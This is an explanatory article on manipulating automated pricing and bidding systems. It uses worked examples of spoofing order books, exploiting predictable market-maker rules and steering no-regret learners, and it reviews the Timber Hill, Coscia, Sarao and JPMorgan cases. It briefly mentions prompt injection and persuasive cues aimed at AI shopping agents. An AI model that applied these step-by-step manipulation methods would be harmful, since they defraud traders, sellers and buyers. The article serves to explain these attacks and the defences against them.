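# Deliberate manipulation of automated pricing and bidding systems

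## How automated prices and bids are set, and what makes them exploitable

Automated pricing and bidding systems set prices, quote in markets, grant loans or bid for advertisements without a person deciding each case. They react to inputs such as orders arriving on an exchange, a competitor's price cut or the number of people who clicked on an ad. People can influence most of these inputs, and some counterparties do so on purpose to make the program deal on terms its owner never meant to offer. The practice is older than language models, and much of what people now fear for AI shopping agents has a precedent in share trading, online retail or crypto lending.

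A program's *response rule* converts its inputs into a price, bid, loan or purchase. The rule may be one line long (charge ten cents less than the cheapest rival), or it may be a neural network that nobody could write down as an explicit rule. Each input is a *signal*, such as an order, a rival's price, a rating or a sentence. An attacker manipulates the program by changing its signals, without breaking into it. The attacker has often never seen the code and needs only a rough idea of how the program responds when a signal changes.

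### Five kinds of system

A *market maker* is a trader that continuously quotes a price to buy and a price to sell, and earns the gap between them. Most now use programs to set these quotes. Such a program might offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, then raise both quotes by a cent after someone buys, because demand may be rising. Many of its signals come from the *order book*, the list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting on an exchange. US share trading averaged $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). How much of that involves automated market makers is less certain. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* put high-frequency trading, a broader category, at just over half of US share volume and 24% to 43% of Europe's, but those figures are undated and probably several years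 old. For the third quarter of 2026, Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape* (2026) lists the rise of non-bank market makers among the trends reshaping US share trading. According to Cboe, slightly more than half of US volume now trades off the exchanges. Dealers there usually base their prices on the public quotes, so a distorted order book can affect those trades too.

The equivalent in online retail is the *repricer*, software that automatically changes a seller's price in response to rivals' prices. A bookseller might set one to stay ten cents below the cheapest other copy but never go under $8. Such algorithms often set the prices on Amazon and similar marketplaces, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal. In a 2025 poll cited in EcomCrew's *How Amazon Quietly Replaced Your Favorite Seller Tools*, 60% of responding sellers used no repricing software, up from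 33% in 2021. EcomCrew's explanation is that Amazon's built-in tools have been displacing third-party ones. If so, some of that 60% may still have automated prices. The trend is clearer outside the marketplaces. Sledge (2026), in *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing'*, reported a Bank of England survey in which about a third of firms planned to introduce market-responsive pricing tools within a year, up from roughly one in five the year before. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, says prices may change more often as a result. That would also give outsiders more occasions to provoke a change.

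Lending programs on blockchains take one cryptocurrency as collateral and lend out another, without a loan officer. Chainlink's *What Are Lending Vaults in Decentralized Finance?* gives the example of a user who deposits Ether to borrow USDC, a coin pegged to the dollar. The program needs the exchange rate to check that the collateral is worth more than the loan. It cannot look up outside prices by itself, so it gets them from a source called an *oracle*. Suppose the program lends up to 75% of the collateral's value, so that Ether worth $1,000 supports a loan of $750. If the oracle's price wrongly doubles, the same Ether supports a loan of $1,500, and the borrower profits by keeping the money and abandoning the collateral. Aave, the largest of these programs, held about $18.5 billion in June 2026, according to the data site DefiLlama. Every Aave market uses oracle data from Chainlink, the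 main supplier. Chainlink's *The oracle platform powering onchain finance* gives the total value secured by the company's oracles as $71.7 billion in May 2026.

An *autobidder* is software that bids in ad auctions for an advertiser, to meet a target or budget the advertiser sets. A shoe shop might tell it to spend no more than $20 on advertising per sale. If the software predicts that one click in twenty leads to a sale, it can bid up to about $1 a click. It bases this prediction on records of past clicks and purchases, so those records are signals too. By April 2024, more than 80% of Google's advertisers were using automated bidding, according to Google's *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*. That share has probably not fallen since. Google now describes automated bidding as the default way to run a search campaign, according to *AI in Google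 Ads* (Coussons, 2026), a marketing agency's compilation.

The newest kind of system is the *language-model agent*, a language model that acts for someone, in this case by searching, buying, bargaining or setting prices. A shopping agent asked for a quiet kettle under $50 might read a dozen listings, pick one and pay for it. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported in September 2026 that Meta's agent, Muse, topped the App Store in the month it launched.

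Measures of how much these agents buy vary widely by source. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running tally by a fraud-prevention company, found 197 times as many agent-placed orders on its network in late November 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, with Muse responsible for about half of them. An increase that large implies a very small starting number. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, says the payment company Stripe recorded only about $20 million of agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, which puts agents' share at roughly 0.05%.

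Far more people take advice from an AI and then buy the product themselves than let an AI buy it for them. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported a 91% rise in visits to US retail sites from links in AI services, and these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). But only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). A seller who can sway an AI's recommendations therefore reaches many more buyers than the number of orders placed by AI agents suggests.

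Agents that bargain or set prices are harder to count and probably rarer. A survey by the software company Salesforce found that 28% of commerce organisations use AI agents for some purpose, but the figure is not specific to pricing. In another vendor's survey, which Chain Store Age reported, 35% of consumers named the chance to negotiate better deals as a reason to embrace agents, which indicates interest more than use.

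Language-model agents read prose, so sellers can influence them with wording that a repricer would ignore. A *cue* is a claim or framing in a product listing that can change an agent's choice, such as "best seller". Its strength can be measured by its *price-equivalent*, the price premium at which an agent chooses the product with the cue only half the time. For example, if an agent chooses equally often between two identical kettles when the one labelled "best seller" costs 8% more, the label's price-equivalent is 8%. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Researchers have also tried it on shopping agents. In bargaining, each party needs to protect its *reservation price*, the worst price it would still accept, because an opponent who learns it has little reason to offer anything better.

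### When an attack pays

An attack on any of these systems makes money if

q × d > C + L

Here q is the quantity the attacker trades at the distorted price, and d is the price shift in the attacker's favour per unit. C is the *cost of manipulation*, what the attacker must spend or risk to move the signal by a given amount. L is the expected loss from penalties or from others trading against the attacker.

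In an invented example, a shop's repricer always charges $1 less than the cheapest rival. That rival asks $21 for a certain board game, so the shop charges $20. The attacker lists a few copies at $15, the repricer drops the shop's price to $14, and the attacker buys 50 copies that will resell at $20, for a gain of 50 × $6 = $300. Before the shop's price fell, four customers bought the decoy copies at $15, which cost the attacker $20. Listing fees were $10, so C is $30. The attacker also has a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 because the marketplace closes the account, and expects to lose $40 to sellers who undercut the resale price, so L is $100 + $40 = $140. The attacker's expected profit is $300 − $30 − $140 = $130.

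Small safeguards can make this attack unprofitable. If the repricer has a floor of $18, d shrinks to $2 and the gain to $100, well under the $170 it must exceed. If the shop cancels half of such orders before shipping, the attacker gets 25 copies on average and gains $150, which is also too little.

The inequality treats d as fixed, which is a simplification. Trading at a distorted price tends to push the price back, so d shrinks as q grows, and a bigger distortion usually costs more to produce. An attacker who can choose the size of the distortion profits most by increasing it until the next cent adds as much to C + L as it brings in. On q units, one more cent brings in q cents, so a large enough trade justifies a very expensive distortion. Exposure is therefore worst where a signal comes from a small market and the attacker can trade on it in a large one. For example, moving the price of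 an obscure token may cost thousands of dollars, while a lending program that relies on that price may have millions to lend.

The left-hand side sometimes has to be read more loosely. For a seller with a persuasive cue, q is the number of sales and d is the premium that the cue supports. For a borrower with overvalued collateral, d is the part of the overvaluation that the borrower can take out as a loan. An advertiser who drains a rival's budget may gain nothing at the distorted price and profit only later, from cheaper auctions after the rival drops out.

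### Four questions to ask of an attack

A system is easier to exploit when C, the cost of forging its signal, is low. Placing an order on an exchange and then cancelling it costs almost nothing, which makes *spoofing* attractive. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel before anyone fills them, to mislead others about supply or demand. Moving a price by actually trading costs more and ties up capital. On a blockchain, however, someone with almost no money may be able to trade with millions by using a *flash loan*, an uncollateralised crypto loan that the borrower must take and repay within one transaction. Text costs the least to forge, because a seller writes a sentence once and it can work on every agent that reads the page. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent browses and fills in forms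 as a human shopper would.

An automated system is easier to exploit when its response is predictable. An attacker who has to guess pays C for an uncertain d, and may be left with goods or shares that nobody will buy at the hoped-for price. An attacker can work out a simple rule after a few trials. A language model is less regular and may choose differently when it sees the same listings twice, but this gives buyers only limited protection, because a seller who deals with thousands of them needs to know only the average effect.

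A pricing rule is also easier to exploit when its response is large relative to the cost of triggering it, as when it moves the price as far for a purchase of one share as for a purchase of a thousand. Floors, caps and size-dependent reactions all help. With shopping agents, the imbalance is easy to miss because each deal is small. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218 over the 2026 peak season, so a cue worth 8% would bring in about $17 an order, but the seller would collect that repeatedly for a sentence that cost nothing.

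How exploitable a system is also depends on whether the victim can undo the deal. Exchanges can cancel some clearly erroneous trades, shops can refuse to ship, and ad platforms refund some of the clicks they judge to be fake. Completed blockchain transactions are usually final. Shoppers can often return a purchase, but they first have to notice that something went wrong, and they are unlikely to notice that an automated agent overpaid by 8%.

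### Manipulation and its look-alikes

People profit at the expense of programs in many ways that are not manipulation. The distinguishing mark is purpose. A manipulator moves a signal because of the response it will set off, and would otherwise have no reason to move it. Four other things can look similar from outside:

- Arbitrage exploits a price difference that the trader did not create, as when someone buys a coin for $100 on one exchange and sells it for $101 on another.
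- Trading on better information also costs a slow program money, but it moves the price towards the truth: a trader sees a frost forecast and buys orange juice futures before the market maker's quotes have caught up.
- Accidental feedback needs no attacker. If one shop's repricer charges 10% more than a rival and the rival's charges 2% less than the first shop, both prices climb by about 8% a round until somebody looks.
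- In collusion the sellers are on the same side and the customers pay, for example when two petrol stations let their programs match each other's increases and never undercut.

Published labels can blur the difference between manipulation and accident. DefiLlama lists an $862,000 loss at Aave in March 2026 under oracle manipulation, but it gives the technique as "Oracle Misconfiguration", which is an accident, and records that the full amount was returned. Pricing software alone is also poor evidence that sellers are colluding. Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao studied nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches and found, according to Knowledge at Wharton, that prices fall where algorithmic pricing is widespread and shoppers consider few options.

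The purpose behind a signal is hardest to judge when the signal is a real trade. Two Norwegian day traders worked out how a program run by the market maker Timber Hill moved its quotes. They bought and sold actual shares at their own risk, but they made some of those trades only to change the program's next quote.

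## Trading against a rule that can be predicted

### The Timber Hill trades

Timber Hill's program quoted prices for three thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange: Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B. After each trade it moved both its buying and selling prices, however few shares had changed hands and even if most of its order was still open. Two traders who did not know each other each spotted the pattern by watching orders and trades, according to Høyesterett (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in their case.

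A trader would begin by buying a fairly large block at Timber Hill's ordinary selling price. The trade confirmation showed that Timber Hill was the seller, and its program responded by raising both its buying and selling prices. The trader then bought a few shares at the new price, fewer than Timber Hill was offering, and the program withdrew the rest of its offer and raised its quotes again. The trader repeated this until Timber Hill's buying price was far enough above the cost of the block, and then sold everything back. The program lowered its quotes during the sale, so the last shares sold for less than the first. Both traders also ran the scheme in reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the block back for less.

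*Robotsaken* ("the robot case"), a presentation on the exchange's investigation (Kjøde, 2010), shows one run in detail, in which several trades of one minimum lot each were followed by a trade against Timber Hill's full volume. On 14 March 2008 the price of Odfjell B swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30, all between November 2007 and March 2008. The gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, together roughly $75,000 at the time, and averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance. Brokerage fees reduced the gains somewhat, and the traders occasionally lost money. The Supreme Court acquitted both by three votes to two, according to *Robotsaken*, a prosecutor's presentation (Knudsen, 2012).

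### Why the small trades worked

In an invented example, a program buys shares at 9.95 and sells them at 10.05, and each purchase from it, whatever the size, raises both prices by 0.05. An attacker buys 5,000 shares at 10.05, then five lots of 100 at 10.10, 10.15, 10.20, 10.25 and 10.30. These six purchases raise the program's buying price by 0.30, to 10.25, and the attacker sells all 5,500 shares back to the program at that price. The shares cost 55,350 and sell for 56,375, for a profit of 1,025.

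The block accounts for 1,000 of this. The five small lots added a net 25, so moving the price was itself profitable. Without the small lots, the attacker would have had to sell the block at 10.00, at a loss of 250. With ten small lots, the profit would have been 2,425. The rule itself sets no limit on the profit, but other traders can limit it if they notice the inflated buying price and sell to the program first. This was less likely because, as Høyesterett pointed out, the shares had few other buyers and sellers and a whole run often took only a few minutes.

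The example favors the attacker by assuming that all the shares can be sold at one price. Suppose instead that the program buys 1,100 shares at a time and lowers its quotes by 0.05 after each purchase. The attacker then sells at 10.25, 10.20, 10.15, 10.10 and 10.05, and still makes 475. The price rises after every 100 shares the attacker buys but falls only after every 1,100 the attacker sells, so the attacker can push it up with very few shares and sell many on the way down.

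Making the program's response depend on trade size removes the attacker's gain. If the quotes rise by 0.05 for every 5,000 shares bought, and in proportion for smaller trades, the block still raises them by 0.05, but each lot of 100 adds only 0.001. After the same six purchases, the program's buying price is 10.005 and the attacker loses 273.50. The program must also lower its quotes at the same rate when the attacker sells. If its buying price did not fall, an attacker could buy 50,000 shares in blocks of 5,000, at an average of 10.275, and sell them all at 10.45.

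Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, proved a general version of this. If trades move prices permanently and the effect does not change over time, the effect must be proportional to trade size. Otherwise, some series of trades has unlimited expected profit and negligible risk relative to that profit. Where trades also have a temporary effect, only the permanent part has to be proportional, so some curved responses are safe. In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), for example, prices respond in proportion to net buying, the curvature comes from the orders that push back against a move, and no round trip makes money on average. Timber Hill's response was far from proportional because it ignored trade size.

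### Programs that learn from their results

A fixed rule like Timber Hill's goes on losing money until somebody changes it. Many pricing and bidding programs instead try out different actions and shift towards those that have paid best. Computer scientists judge such programs by their *regret*. After T rounds,

regret = (total payoff from the best single action, repeated every round) − (total payoff the program received)

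If a bidding program earned $40 over 100 auctions and a constant bid of 30 cents would have earned $55, its regret is $15. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

Low regret often doesn't protect a program from exploitation, because of how most low-regret algorithms achieve it. A *mean-based* algorithm rarely plays an action whose past results are clearly worse than another's. More exactly, if an action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm plays it with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Common versions of several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises an action's odds each time it earns a high payoff. An opponent can cheaply build up a good record for some action and then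 profit while the program keeps choosing it.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* for a seller who faces the same buyer repeatedly. In their example, converted to dollars, an item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller $300 over 1,200 rounds.

The seller can do better by offering a choice between bidding $1 and bidding nothing. For the first 600 rounds a $1 bid wins the item for free, and after that the winner pays the full $1. The buyer's program keeps a separate record for each value. In the 25-cent rounds, bidding has gained 25 cents per round and now loses 75 cents, so the program keeps bidding for another 200 rounds before its record turns negative. In the 50-cent rounds, the record doesn't turn negative before the end. The seller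 therefore sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400, which brings in $400.

The program ended with essentially no regret. In the 50-cent rounds it broke even, as it would have by not bidding. The guarantee held, but the seller still earned a third more than an honest price would have brought.

Braverman and colleagues showed that, with more bid levels, a seller can take almost all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer. The same scheme works whatever the buyer's values are. But it depends on getting the program to bid more than an item is worth, which a sensible bidder never does in the usual ad-auction formats. Against a mean-based program that never overbids, the seller's best plan is to start with a high minimum price and lower it over time. In the example, a minimum of 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and 25 cents afterwards brings in $350. When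 the item is worth $1, the program keeps bidding 50 cents to the end, because that bid built up a lead in total profit while the 25-cent bid was winning nothing.

### A game with numbers

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis from auctions to any repeated game in which two players choose among a fixed set of actions. It compares the opponent's earnings with the *Stackelberg value*, the most an opponent can earn per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, when the program plays its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can get very close to this value against any no-regret program by repeating that strategy. Whether it can earn more depends on the game and the algorithm.

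They gave a small game in which it can. The opponent picks the row and the program picks the column. Each cell below lists the opponent's payoff first and the program's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the program plays Right, which would give it a payoff of 2. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the program's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

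Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and a simplified program always picks the column with the highest total so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Left's total rises to 50, Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0, so the program plays Left and the opponent earns nothing. The opponent then plays Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left's total drops by 1 a round and reaches 0 after 50 rounds. The program then switches to Right, because Middle's total is still −450. Middle gains 1 a round but only gets back to 0 at the end of the game, so the program stays on Right for the last 450 rounds. The opponent earns about 900 in total.

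The program finishes with a total of about 0. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned 0, so it again has no regret. Its mistake shows up only in the rounds where it played Right. The opponent played Bottom in all of them, and playing Middle in those rounds would have earned 450 more.

*Swap regret* measures this kind of mistake. For each action, it counts how much better the program would have done by switching to the best single alternative in every round where it played that action, and it adds these amounts together. Here the total is about 450. Deng and colleagues proved that if a program's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, an opponent can get no more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that vanishes in the long run. The same limit applies to every no-regret program if the program has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other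 side's loss.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why the trick fails against a program without swap regret. Such a program in effect keeps a separate set of results for each action it plays. When it moves to Right, it starts a fresh set, in which Middle soon looks best, and the opponent gets −2 instead of 2. This defence is readily available, because a known method converts any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret. Braverman and colleagues built a similar defence for their buyer. The buyer's program also checks whether it would have done better by bidding as it does when the item is worth less. With this check, it would have stopped overpaying much sooner in the 50-cent rounds, and the seller could earn no more in the long run than by charging a fixed price.

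However, the protection can take a long time to take effect. Suppose an opponent earns 1 whenever the program plays Left and nothing when it plays Right, while the program earns 0 from Left and 0.01 from Right. The program should play Right, but the 0.01 difference gives it little to learn from. With a swap regret of only 0.005 a round, it could still be playing Left half the time. The opponent would then earn 0.50 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0, as in Hartline's version of this game.

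Budgets cause a different problem, because a program with limited money must choose between spending now and saving, and an opponent can make either choice look bad in hindsight. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), no program with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent, let alone low swap regret. Many autobidders have budgets, so the standard defence does not apply to them directly. Swap regret is also the wrong measure in games more complicated than a single table of payoffs. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) replaces it with a stricter measure, profile swap regret, and proves that for a broad class of games a program is safe from this kind of manipulation exactly when it has no profile swap regret.

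It is less clear how much of this an attacker could use in practice. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that finding a nearly optimal plan against a known mean-based program is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP. This gives the defender little protection, since an attacker needs only a profitable plan, and "Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom" takes little computation. A better reason for caution is that the victim may not end up worse off. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, note that in some games, including some models of price competition, both sides can gain when one steers the other, though they exclude auctions from this. Evidence about real programs is also more limited than evidence about idealised ones. Braverman and colleagues cite data from Bing in which most advertisers'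 bids were consistent with no-regret learning, but no-regret programs need not be mean-based.

### Randomising or hiding the rule

An obvious defense is to make the program harder to predict, and this requires some randomness. If a program's choice follows mechanically from the past, an opponent who knows the rule can set the payoff of the chosen action to 0 in every round and the payoff of every other action to 1. The program then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds. Hartline uses this argument to show that no deterministic algorithm can be no-regret against every opponent.

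But the attacks above work even against multiplicative weights, which already randomises, because the attacker needs to predict only its average behaviour. In the share-trading example, suppose a coin flip after each purchase determines whether the program's quotes rise by 0.10 or stay the same. The average rise is still 0.05, and the attacker's expected profit is still 1,025. Only six of the 64 equally likely sequences of coin flips lose money, and the worst loss is 550. An attacker who watches the quotes can do better by buying more small lots after a run of unlucky flips.

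The case for randomness is stronger in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, as is roughly true between a day trader and a market maker. No-regret programs are already fairly safe there, since an opponent can gain at most the value of the game plus the program's regret. It was not known how much of that regret an opponent could collect. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives explicit strategies that collect nearly all of it, up to a constant factor, against a program with a constant learning rate and exact information.

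Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, then asked whether random errors in the program's records would protect it. They considered programs that also learn more slowly over time, and opponents who never see the errors. Under these conditions, an opponent who repeats one fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount, however long the game lasts. At the usual learning rate, an opponent who keeps adjusting can still gain an amount proportional to √T, where T is the number of rounds, provided the opponent can profit from the program's average response. This is the same order of growth as without noise. Over 10,000 rounds √T is 100, so the average gain per round is small and shrinks as the game continues. It is small because the game is zero-sum, and the noise does little to reduce it when the opponent keeps adjusting.

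Even if the rule is hidden, an opponent can *probe* the program, which means sending it cheap signals to see what it does. After the first trial of Svend Egil Larsen, one of the two Norwegian traders, Information Age reported that he found Timber Hill's program "fairly obvious". He said, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." In the invented example, buying 100 shares and selling them straight back costs 5, and doing the same with 1,000 costs 50, so the attacker learns for 55 that trade size makes no difference. The coin-flipping version takes longer to work out, but 25 tests of 100 shares would cost 125 on average and give the average rise to within about 0.01. The attacker pays for the tests once and can use the knowledge until the rule changes.

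In theory, secrecy can protect a program from exploitation. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, studied an opponent who knows that a program is no-regret but does not know its payoffs. They constructed two games that look identical to the opponent. Whatever method the opponent uses, some no-regret program holds the opponent below the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. An opponent who also knows something about how the program updates can do better. If the program uses a standard update with known step sizes, for example, the opponent can spend a vanishing share of the rounds estimating the program's payoffs and the rest exploiting them. Secrecy therefore helps most if the rule is also unusual, since most existing no-regret algorithms, as Zhang and colleagues note, behave much like the ones they could exploit.

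Some attacks need little of the hidden information. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' scheme doesn't need to know what the items are worth to the buyer, and the opponent in Deng and colleagues' work can use a single plan against any mean-based algorithm. Hiding which of these algorithms a program uses doesn't protect it if all the likely candidates share the weakness.

A more useful defence is to detect the attack, since probing and exploitation both leave evidence. The Oslo exchange's surveillance system automatically flagged the two traders' patterns several times. The experts in the case told the Supreme Court that a rational participant who saw the pattern repeat would understand it and adapt. The court added that a firm may reasonably keep a flawed rule if a better one would cost more than the losses. Timber Hill eventually dropped its rule of moving its quotes after every trade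 regardless of size.

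## Orders placed in order to be cancelled

The two Norwegian traders had to buy and sell shares to move Timber Hill's quotes, but a spoofer moves other traders' quotes by placing orders and hoping nobody fills them.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose 1,000 shares are waiting on each side of the book for some share, as in the "before" column below. Several programs quote prices in it, and each estimates the share's value as

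midpoint + 5 cents × (B − S) / (B + S)

The midpoint is halfway between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price. B is the number of shares that waiting buyers want, and S is the number that waiting sellers offer. At first B equals S, so the estimate is $10.01.

| Price | Before | With the spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 600 to sell | 600 to sell |
| $10.03 | none | 3,800 to sell (false) |
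| $10.02 | 400 to sell | 400 to sell |
| $10.00 | 400 to buy | 400 to buy |
| $9.99 | none | 200 to buy (genuine) |
| $9.98 | 600 to buy | 600 to buy |

The spoofer starts with a genuine order to buy 200 shares at $9.99, a price at which nobody is yet willing to sell. The spoofer then adds a false order to sell 3,800 shares at $10.03. B is now 1,200 and S is 4,800, so the programs' estimate drops by 5 × 0.6 = 3 cents, to $9.98. The programs withdraw their offers to buy at $10.00, and one of them sells the spoofer 200 shares at $9.99, a cent above its new estimate. The spoofer cancels the false order, the book returns to balance, and the estimate goes back to $10.01.

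The spoofer then does the same in reverse, with a genuine order to sell 200 shares at $10.03 and a false order to buy 3,800 at $9.99. The estimate rises to $10.04 and a program buys at $10.03. The spoofer has made 4 cents a share, or $8 in total, and a computer can repeat the cycle many times an hour.

Apart from prosecution, the spoofer's main risk is that somebody fills the false order. Suppose a pension fund buys 2,000 shares while the false sell order is in the book. It buys the 400 shares at $10.02 and then 1,600 from the spoofer at $10.03. The spoofer has sold 1,600 shares without owning them. If the price reaches $10.10 before the spoofer can buy them back, the loss is $112, which wipes out the profit from 14 successful cycles.

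Spoofers tend to place false orders behind other people's and cancel them quickly, but orders placed further back move the price less. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which false buy orders raised the price most when they sat just behind the best buying price.

### Why programs read the book at all

A program that ignored waiting orders would be immune to this manipulation, but it would give up useful information. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured how useful that information is for six large Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. They called the book sell-heavy when sellers were offering more than twice as many shares at the lowest selling price as buyers wanted at the highest buying price, and buy-heavy in the opposite case. In Apple shares, orders for immediate sale arrived about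 ten times as often when the book was sell-heavy as when it was buy-heavy.

The tilt also affects how quickly a waiting order fills. An order to buy Apple shares at the best buying price had a 22% chance of filling within a second in a sell-heavy book, 15% in a balanced one and 12% in a buy-heavy one. A spoofer who wants to buy would therefore like to raise the chance from 15% to 22% by making a balanced book look sell-heavy. But these figures mostly describe genuine imbalances, and a false one may provoke a weaker reaction if other traders recognize it as false.

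Cancelling an order is not suspicious in itself, because market makers cancel and replace orders all the time to keep their quotes current. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of the Nasdaq orders that named a price limit, half of them in less than a second. To identify a spoofer, an investigator has to look at how a trader's large and small orders relate to each other.

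### Coscia, Sarao and JPMorgan

In 2011 Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used a program that did roughly what the example describes. It placed small orders on one side of the book and large ones on the other. It cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if they began to fill or the small order had filled. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 2017, about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled, but fewer than 0.1% of his large ones did. He made about $1.4 million in under three months and received a three-year prison sentence. He was the first person convicted under the ban on spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

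Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in London. His program typically kept four to six very large sell orders open, several price steps above the best selling price, and moved them with the market so that they were unlikely to be filled. On 6 May 2010 the orders totalled about $200 million, and according to the charges he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, put his profit that day at about $879,000. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to give up about $12.9 million in gains from his scheme.

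That same afternoon, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash. The CFTC held Sarao's orders responsible for a significant imbalance in the order book, which it treated as one of the conditions behind the crash. An earlier report, issued by the CFTC and the US securities regulator in 2010, did not mention him and focused on a fund's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Sarao also switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but Wang and colleagues note that later analysis has cast doubt on his role in causing the crash. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested whether he helped cause it.

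JPMorgan's case was much larger. In 2020 the CFTC found that the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious-metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The bank paid $920 million: $172 million in gains, $312 million in compensation for other traders' losses and a $436 million penalty. In 2022 a jury convicted two of its former precious-metals traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak. FastBull reports that in the CFTC's parallel civil case, Smith must also pay $200,000 and is banned from trading for three years, while Nowak must pay $150,000 and is banned for six months.

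### Recent enforcement

The latest US cases are small by comparison. In May 2026 the CFTC fined Sidney Lebental, a New York trader, $200,000 and banned him from trading for a month over about 50 instances of spoofing in Treasury futures, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Orders New York Trader To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2026). He neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Orrick (2026), he placed false orders mainly in one futures contract and profited on related futures and on Treasury bonds. An exchange that monitors only its own order book could miss the profitable trades in such a scheme.

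In September 2025 Brett Falloon and his firm, Flatiron Futures Traders, agreed to pay $200,000 for spoofing in share-index futures. His false orders were for five times as many contracts as his genuine ones (Banares, 2025, *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*). Three months later the CFTC permanently dropped its case against the energy trading firm Logista Advisors, which it had accused of spoofing hundreds of futures contracts in 2020 (A&O Shearman, 2025, *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*). Prison is still possible, and Appel (2026) reported one such case in June in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*.

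In October 2026, Chinese regulators in Guangdong penalized a futures trader surnamed Cheng. From July 2023 to August 2024, he repeatedly placed and cancelled large orders while trading in the opposite direction, and gained 1.58 million yuan (a little over $200,000). The regulators confiscated the gain and fined him three times that amount, according to 东方财富网's *获利158万元，罚没634万元！一自然人操纵期货市场领罚单* (2026). Under that penalty, a trader caught less than one time in four would still profit on average.

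Disciplinary notices about disruptive trading at CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, fell sharply in 2025, according to Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026). This could mean less spoofing, less enforcement or better-hidden spoofing. Weaker enforcement would matter because spoofers seem to respond to legal risk. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) compares Canadian shares that also trade in the US, and so fall under US law, with shares listed only in Canada. In the five days after US regulators announced a manipulation case, apparent spoofing fell in the first group relative to the second.

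They found a much larger drop after the US Senate passed the Dodd-Frank Act in May 2010. That result is less convincing because their data start on 3 May, so the period before the vote is less than three weeks long and includes the Flash Crash.

### Who loses money

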